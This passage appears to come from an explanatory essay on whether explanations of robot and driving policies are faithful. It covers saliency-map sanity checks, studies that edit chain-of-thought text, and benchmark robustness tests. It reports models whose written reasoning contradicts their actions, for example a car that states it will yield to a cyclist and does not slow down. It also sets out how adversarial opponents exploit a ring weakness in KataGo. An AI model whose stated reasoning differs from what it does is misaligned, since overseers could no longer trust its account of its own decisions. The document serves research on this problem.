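Sparse autoencoders and activation injection require researchers with full access to the network. Someone who only wants to know why a robot put an egg in the left-hand carton would prefer an explanation that comes with the movement. Software can colour the camera image to show which pixels influenced the output. Some policies write a sentence before they move, such as "the egg is brown, so it goes on the left", and a world-action model predicts a video of what will happen next. Any of these can look right and still be wrong. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what caused the decision. Researchers test this by changing what it identifies and checking whether the movement changes to match.

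### How software draws a heat map

A *heat map*, or saliency map, colours each pixel according to its influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. Let x be the pixels and S(x) the network's score for one option, such as the left-hand carton. The map is then

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which measures how much the score responds to a very small change in each pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared this method with several others based on it:

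- *Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Integrated gradients* combines the gradients from a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one.
- *Guided backpropagation* works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU.
- *GradCAM* uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map.

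The researchers then replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains learned decisions should change. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several groups of layers had become random, although the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original map. A made-up image of three pixels, with values 0, 0.9 and 1, shows how this can happen. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is just the list of weights:

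| | Dark pixel | First bright pixel | Second bright pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trained weights times input | 0 | −0.27 | 0.2 |
| Random weights | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Random weights times input | 0 | 0.18 | −0.5 |

If the colours show only the size of each product, both maps highlight the bright pixels. The viewer recognises the object in them because it was in the image, regardless of how the network used it.

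In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had led to the answer. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced maps much like those of the methods that failed.

These failures depend partly on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images that contain more than one object, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps for trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked different from its maps for random ones. A photograph of a single bird, or of a single egg on a bare table, makes a poor test because any method that traces edges will outline the object. Even a good heat map couldn't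 show whether the robot sorts eggs by colour or by size, because both properties involve the same pixels.

### A tunnel in Breakout

Researchers have often used heat maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. They make some of these maps by blurring or covering part of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used heat maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

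In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and knocking a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. A heat map of a trained agent highlighted the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent had learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues tested this by using an editable version of the game to move the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. It also didn't carry over when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

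In the maze game Amidar, the heat maps highlighted the displayed score. When researchers froze that score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent earned fewer points, typically because it died early, yet the heat maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score display mattered, but not which changes to it would do the most harm. Measurements also found practically no relation between how strongly enemies were highlighted and how close they were to the player, although viewers had the impression that closer enemies were highlighted more.

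Atrey and colleagues tested only one type of agent on two games, so their results don't show how often such explanations fail. They recommend using heat maps to find ideas to test, which seems right for robots too. In the driving example from de Haan and colleagues, a heat map that highlighted the dashboard's brake light would have been a good reason to cover the dashboard and test the car again.

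### Text that comes before the movement

*Embodied chain-of-thought* is text that a robot policy writes before it acts. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) trains a vision-language-action model to write about its plan, the current subtask, the motion and what it sees. The model generates this text one token at a time, then generates the action the same way, with the text as part of its input.

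Other pretrained models supplied the contents of the training text by labelling existing recordings, without input from the people who steered the robots. The policy therefore learns to write a plausible account of a movement, which may differ from the operator's reasons and from the computation that produces the policy's own movements.

π0.7 uses shorter text, an approach it takes from π0.5. According to Ai and colleagues, a separate high-level policy turns a task such as "clean the kitchen" into the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". That phrase joins the main model's prompt, and the part of the network that produces the movement has access to the activations computed from the prompt and the camera images.

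Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o),

where o is the observation, z the text and a the action. The observation appears in both factors, so the network can choose the action directly from the camera image and ignore the text. Under their strict definition of faithfulness, each step of the reasoning depends only on the step before it, and the action depends only on the last step. If someone changes "left" to "right" in that step, the robot has to go right.

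Taken literally, this would work badly for picking up an egg, because a sentence can't specify the egg's position to the millimetre. A robot needs its cameras to grip the egg, even if the text decides which carton it goes into. A more practical test is whether changing the text changes the part of the movement it describes.

Reasoning text can also improve a robot's performance without explaining its decisions, so higher success rates aren't evidence that the text is faithful. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that improves performance *functional* and treat this property as separate from faithfulness.

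### Editing the reasoning

One test makes the robot act before it has finished writing out its reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) requests an action after the first i steps of reasoning and measures its distance from the action after all the steps. A large distance shows that the later text affected the movement. The distance was notably small even with no reasoning at all, so the full text had changed the action relatively little. The paper suggests this is because the model was developed from OpenVLA, which acts without written reasoning. The measure also can't show whether text affects the movement in the way its words suggest, since nonsense text might change the action too.

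Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, included nonsense in their test. They used DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes new reasoning before every ten actions, and replaced its text in the same 100 simulated episodes each time:

| Text the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Wrong objects | 87% |
| Opposite actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
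| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The text did affect the movement. About a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks had different gripper commands from the original run, but reversing the stated action changed the commands no more often than deleting the text did.

The researchers also compared the policy's text output with what its gripper did next. After text describing an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and moved no more than 2 mm in the other 76.1% of cases. Some of the cases with little movement may not be contradictions, since the text can describe a planned grasp while the arm is still moving toward the object, but this doesn't explain the opposite movements. After text describing a release, the gripper closed nearly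 three times as often as it opened.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a much larger effect in the same model. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in one scene, so only language can tell the robot which goal to pursue. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
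| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | The policy's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the best evidence. The policy received the same wrong instruction in both, and correct reasoning raised its success on all ten tasks. Text that merely described a decision already made from the image could not have raised success. Performance only partly recovered, however. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. The wrong instruction may have influenced the movement directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted it.

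The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In an earlier run, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3 to 6 points on three other groups, where the robot can tell more of what to do from the scene alone. The average loss over all four groups was about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues used tasks from all four groups in their main experiments, but their result for wrong object names makes a loss of more than about 5 points unlikely. Some of the disagreement therefore remains, perhaps because the two teams changed the names differently.

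Other models rely more on their reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning described one task and the instruction another. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed task.

Research on language models suggests when a system's decisions will depend on the reasoning it writes out. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which argues that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps must contain the computation it needs. When the researchers inserted a wrong step, the final answer changed accordingly. DeepThinkVLA succeeded 91% of the time without any text, so it had little need for written reasoning on those tasks. The text might matter more in a longer job, where the robot has to keep track of what it has already done.

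### A car that slows down

Corrected text had a clearer effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that Karnik and colleagues also tested. In one scene, the car was approaching a junction where it had to turn left. The model wrote that the car should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with text about the yellow left-turn arrow, the model planned a path in which the car slowed towards a stop. The planned path's average distance from the one actually driven fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

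They then automated the corrections. A second network read the camera images and the unfinished text, and estimated the probability that the finished text would be correct. If the estimate was too low, the network raised the probability of the more promising next words. This raised the share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 simulated drives where the original system had strayed furthest from the recorded path, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Over all 888 drives, the reduction was small and could have been due to chance.

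In the 300 difficult drives, the corrected text mentioned braking more than twice as often, and the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled. The driving model stayed the same, so these changes came from the text.

This doesn't make every sentence the model writes faithful. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of a model from the same family, before and after reinforcement learning, in 200 scenes. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse. In another scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

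### Correcting a robot in words

When the text does influence a robot's movement, people can use the text to correct the robot without retraining. Trinh and colleagues report that in the original work on embodied chain-of-thought, rewriting the text based on human feedback, once per attempt, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. This improvement is good evidence that the text affected the robot's behaviour.

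A person can coach π0.7 through an unfamiliar job, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, by giving it one subtask at a time. Engineers can then train the high-level policy on those instructions so that it can give them in the person's place. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin, the reverse of what its training data showed. It followed these instructions much better than earlier models did, so its prompt can override behaviour learned from the demonstrations.

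Written reasoning can also reveal mistakes. DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a coffee pot when its gripper was empty, an error that anyone watching could have noticed. Automatically correcting such text raised the accuracy of its statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate across 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. If the movement doesn't depend on the text, a supervisor who stops the robot at every false sentence will interrupt some good grasps and miss some bad ones.

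*Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the outcome of the robot's movements the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". According to Karnik and colleagues, the paper's remedy is to select candidate actions that follow the plan. The plan then affects the decision, because a different plan could lead to a different choice, but it doesn't explain where the candidates came from.

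### Training the text and the movement to agree

Foutter and colleagues tried to build agreement into a driving model through training. Its text has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision such as "yield". A second network, Pinocchio, checks five pairs:

- the camera image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
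- the decision and the planned path
- the justification and the planned path

Pinocchio estimates the probability c that each pair is consistent. The model's reward combines the accuracy of its path with the sum of log c over the five pairs. If four pairs have c = 0.9 and the fifth has c = 0.2, the sum is about −2.03. Raising the fifth to 0.9 would increase the sum to about −0.53, so a single contradiction can lower the reward considerably.

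In about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the model's five pairs were all consistent 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for an accurate path. Its path error was about 4% larger than that model's. Google's Gemini produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and also judged whether the pairs were consistent, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the pair.

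The team also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The new model gave both a suitable explanation and a suitable path for only five of them (7.6%). The paper describes this as 1.6 times the result for Alpamayo 1.5, but that model succeeded on about three images (4.6%), and a difference of two could easily be chance.

Foutter and colleagues prove that any policy that is faithful in their strict sense would pass all five checks, but they point out that an unfaithful policy could pass too. It could choose its path directly from the image and then write a matching explanation. Consistency checks can expose some unfaithful explanations, but researchers still have to change the text to show that it causes the movement.

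### Watching the predicted video

A world-action model such as DreamZero generates video of what it predicts will happen, so a viewer can often see a mistake coming. Ye and colleagues observed that the predicted video closely matched the robot's actual movement, including when the robot did badly.

This agreement doesn't prove that the prediction guides the arm. One network produces both the predicted video and the action, so if it gets the scene wrong, both could be wrong even if the video has no effect on the action. Similarly, the communicating agents described earlier sent messages that matched their moves because the same layers produced both. A direct test would keep the camera images the same, change the predicted video so that the gripper reaches for a different egg, and see whether the arm reaches for that egg.

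The fastest version of DreamZero makes the video harder to use as an explanation. The ordinary version removes noise from the video and the action together over several steps. To save time, Ye and colleagues trained a version called DreamZero-Flash to produce a finished action while the video is still mostly noise. A partly noisy video in training is

z_t = t × (real video) + (1 − t) × (noise),

and t averages 0.125, so the mixture is on average only one eighth real video. The model then needs one step instead of four and loses little performance. To show a viewer a clear video, the system would probably have to keep refining the picture after it had chosen the action. Any details that appeared only then could not have influenced the choice.

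π0.7 keeps the picture and the action more separate. An image generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy receives this picture as an input. Ai and colleagues found that these pictures improved performance on complicated instructions, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate, so they evidently affect what the robot does. The policy can also work without them, since only a quarter of its training examples included one.

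An engineer can replace the picture and see whether the arm follows the new one. If it does, the picture explains why the arm put the brown egg in the left-hand carton, but not why the generator drew the egg there.

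## Is testing enough if the reasons cannot be traced?

A farm that buys an egg-packing robot could ignore explanations and judge the robot by how many eggs it breaks. Heat maps, written reasoning and predicted video can all be wrong about what caused a movement, so a long record of good results might be a better reason to trust the robot. Philosophers have mostly debated this argument in the context of hospitals and courts. Experiments on simulated robot arms and a Go program show how far it holds for machines that act.

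### The case for counting results

Medicine often relies on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible theory, a hospital may be putting patients at risk when it rejects the more accurate of two systems because it can't trace that system's reasons.

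Testing can also put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a robot packs n eggs without breaking any. If its true breakage rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 eggs without a break, we can be 95% confident that the breakage rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the next eggs, bowls and cartons resemble the ones in the test.

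People's decisions are hard to trace too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons, but those reasons don't reveal the brain processes that led to the decision, and people are often mistaken about their own motives. Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to some explanation, but they object to demanding that it expose a machine's inner workings when nobody demands this of a judge.

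Hill restates this argument as two premises in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

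The comparison with people has another weakness when applied to robots. An employer who has watched someone pack eggs for a week can safely assume that the person will cope if the bowl moves, because people have similar bodies and abilities. Watching a robot controlled by a neural network for a week may not justify the same assumption.

### Could a robot use a model that people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a model can often be explainable without being less accurate. When the inputs already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past offences, a short list of rules can often predict about as well as a neural network. An explanation added afterwards only approximates the network, so it must be wrong about the network in some cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations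 of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians make more accurate decisions when a system assists them.

A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This matched the hospital records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so the network's prediction would have passed a test on more records from the same hospitals. But if a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home, it would have removed the care that made the prediction true. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and change it.

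Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to a robot that works from camera images. Three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 450,000 numbers, none of which identifies an egg on its own. Researchers have built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples and display the matches. But these classifiers do tasks such as naming a bird, which is simpler than gripping an egg that is starting to slip.

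A partial solution is to have one network find the objects and pass their positions to a hand-written controller. An engineer can then check whether the network located an egg correctly, but not how it did so. This works for rigid objects on a table, but less well for a towel, whose state a few positions can't describe. No fully readable model seems to match a policy such as π0 on tasks of that kind, so for now engineers can realistically choose only which parts to keep readable. For example, a fixed limit on gripping force needs no neural network.

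### High scores that depend on the furniture

Most developers of vision-language-action models report results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten household tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. They therefore changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, while keeping every task possible. They then ran each task 50 times with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

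OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90% on the original benchmark. When objects were moved, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, and π0.5 kept a success rate of 38% on one group of tasks. Small changes to the task were about as damaging, even when Zhou and colleagues built the new task from parts of the training tasks. In one example, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when asked to do one after the other. New appearances and wordings did less harm.

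Other trials suggest why. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they put a tin of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised movements and layouts. The arm also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters, but this is weaker evidence because each scene in that group of tasks has its own object to fetch.

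Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on the same benchmark with seven kinds of change. Two of the models scored as follows:

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| The arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| The camera's viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| The wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| The layout of the objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |
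| The background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| The lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |

π0 got 70.4% for a changed layout here, but 0% when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. One reason is that the layout category in *LIBERO-Plus* includes trials that only add distracting objects, which π0 mostly ignored. The distance also matters. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success collapsed once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units. A headline figure for robustness therefore depends heavily on which changes the testers chose and how large they made them.

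A good score can be misleading about why a model succeeds. OpenVLA-OFT scored 81.5% with reworded instructions largely because it made little use of the words. Fei and colleagues found that deleting the instructions made almost no difference on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

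They investigated the lighting result in the same way. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when the main camera's image was blacked out and only the camera on the robot's wrist was working. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 68.2% under new lighting, compared with 85.8% for the version that had one. A buyer who knows this would know to test what happens when the wrist camera gets dirty, which the lighting score alone would not have suggested.

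### Newer models on the changed benchmark

Models from 2026 do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world-action model that scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across the seven kinds of change, 2.1 points above π0.5. From a new starting pose, the model succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for π0. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a larger drop for another model, ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the changed tasks. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 trials on the original benchmark (96.75%) and in 8,027 of 10,030 trials on the changed tasks (80.03%). The standard error of the first figure is about 0.4 points. More trials on the original benchmark would have reduced that error, but they would not have revealed the 17-point drop.

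The improvement since 2025 is real, but the seven kinds of change in *LIBERO-Plus* are now public, so developers can choose designs that handle them. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of how a policy handles changes that no benchmark includes. Reporting results separately for each kind of change helps. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) does this for *LIBERO-PRO*, with 200 trials per group of tasks, so a reader can see whether a policy works with a new colour but fails with a new position.

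### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even systems much better at their tasks than these robots can have serious weaknesses that users miss. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human player, and people had used it for years without finding a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found one by training an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the weights.

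The resulting opponent, trained with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a setting well above human level. It otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, so its estimates gave no useful warning of the loss.

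Giving KataGo more time per move reduced the problem but did not solve it. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. No human player of comparable strength would lose like this, which counts against the claim that untraceable reasoning is no worse in a machine than in a person.

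The ring was the second weakness to be found. An earlier opponent had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, and won 99.9% of games against a version that did no search. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, that opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new opponent against the corrected program, and that opponent found the ring.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. Each row below gives the result of a ring attack adapted to that defence:

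| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training on rings, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers received different amounts of training, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Tseng and colleagues found that defended programs took more computation to beat, and that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Yet every defence failed against a new attacker. They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. The December 2023 version gave away two stones for no reason and lost 91% of games at a lower search setting.

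### What a mechanism adds to a test

In both cases, testers discovered the failures before anyone could explain them. Nobody found the ring by reading KataGo's weights, and moving a bowl in a simulator requires no access to the neural network. These cases support better testing, including tests in which an opponent looks for failures, more than they support requiring every system to produce explanations of its decisions.

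The attempts to repair KataGo show the limits of this approach. Each repair dealt with known examples, but there are very many kinds of ring, with different sizes, contents and connections to the rest of the board. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer suggests that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. If so, any one attacker would find only one or two of many flaws, and correcting those would leave the others.

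An idea about the mechanism also led to one of the most useful tests. KataGo's developer had proposed that its type of network evaluates groups of stones by a local method that fails for large rings. If so, a network that compares distant parts of the board directly should do better. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to about the level of top professionals, and it also lost to the ring attack. This makes the self-play training a more likely cause, though a much larger network of the new type might still avoid the problem.

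Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo by comparing its activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer and differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on rings changed the activations in much the same places. Researchers could use this pattern to search for other positions that produce it, instead of waiting for an attacker to find them.

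A suspected mechanism can guide tests of robots too. If a robot's movements are tied to places, as Grant and colleagues concluded, the next test should shift the whole scene. Even if that conclusion is wrong, testers would learn more from this than from another thousand trials with the original layout.

### A flight recorder for robots

Some failures will get past any test, and someone then has to find out what happened. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could establish how an accident happened and who was responsible.

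For a policy like π0, a useful record of each decision would include the camera images, the instruction, the joint angles, the random numbers the policy started from and the resulting commands. This is practical to store, since at two decisions a second, three uncompressed images of the size above come to about 26 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift.

Such a log lists events. It might show that at 14:03 the cameras recorded a large brown egg on the right of the bowl, and that the arm then carried it to the left-hand carton. It would not show whether the policy responded to the egg's colour or its size. But if investigators also have the exact weights, they can use the log to rerun the decision with the egg made white in the images. Seeing whether the arm still goes left can reveal the reason for its choice. METR could not do this for most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

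### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains a duty of this kind. It covers control systems that have "self-evolving" behaviour and work with some autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Where software performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes close, the system must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for a year.

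These records exist only to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. The duty doesn't extend to ordinary decisions such as where to put an egg. "Self-evolving" also may not include a policy whose weights stay fixed after training, as π0's do.

The EU's AI Act separately requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Article 13 also requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. Their instructions must state the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce either. A manufacturer that knew its robot failed from an unusual starting pose would have to disclose this. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article's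 requirement for test results is firmer than its requirement for explanations.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The duties that apply to a particular robot arm depend on how the Act and the Machinery Regulation divide responsibility for it.

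Article 86 comes closest to giving people a right to know the reason for a decision. If an organisation relies on one of the listed high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. It covers decisions about people, such as a refused loan, and does not require anyone to explain the activations inside a network. A worker injured by a robot arm would probably have to rely on the event log and on investigators who could rerun the decision.
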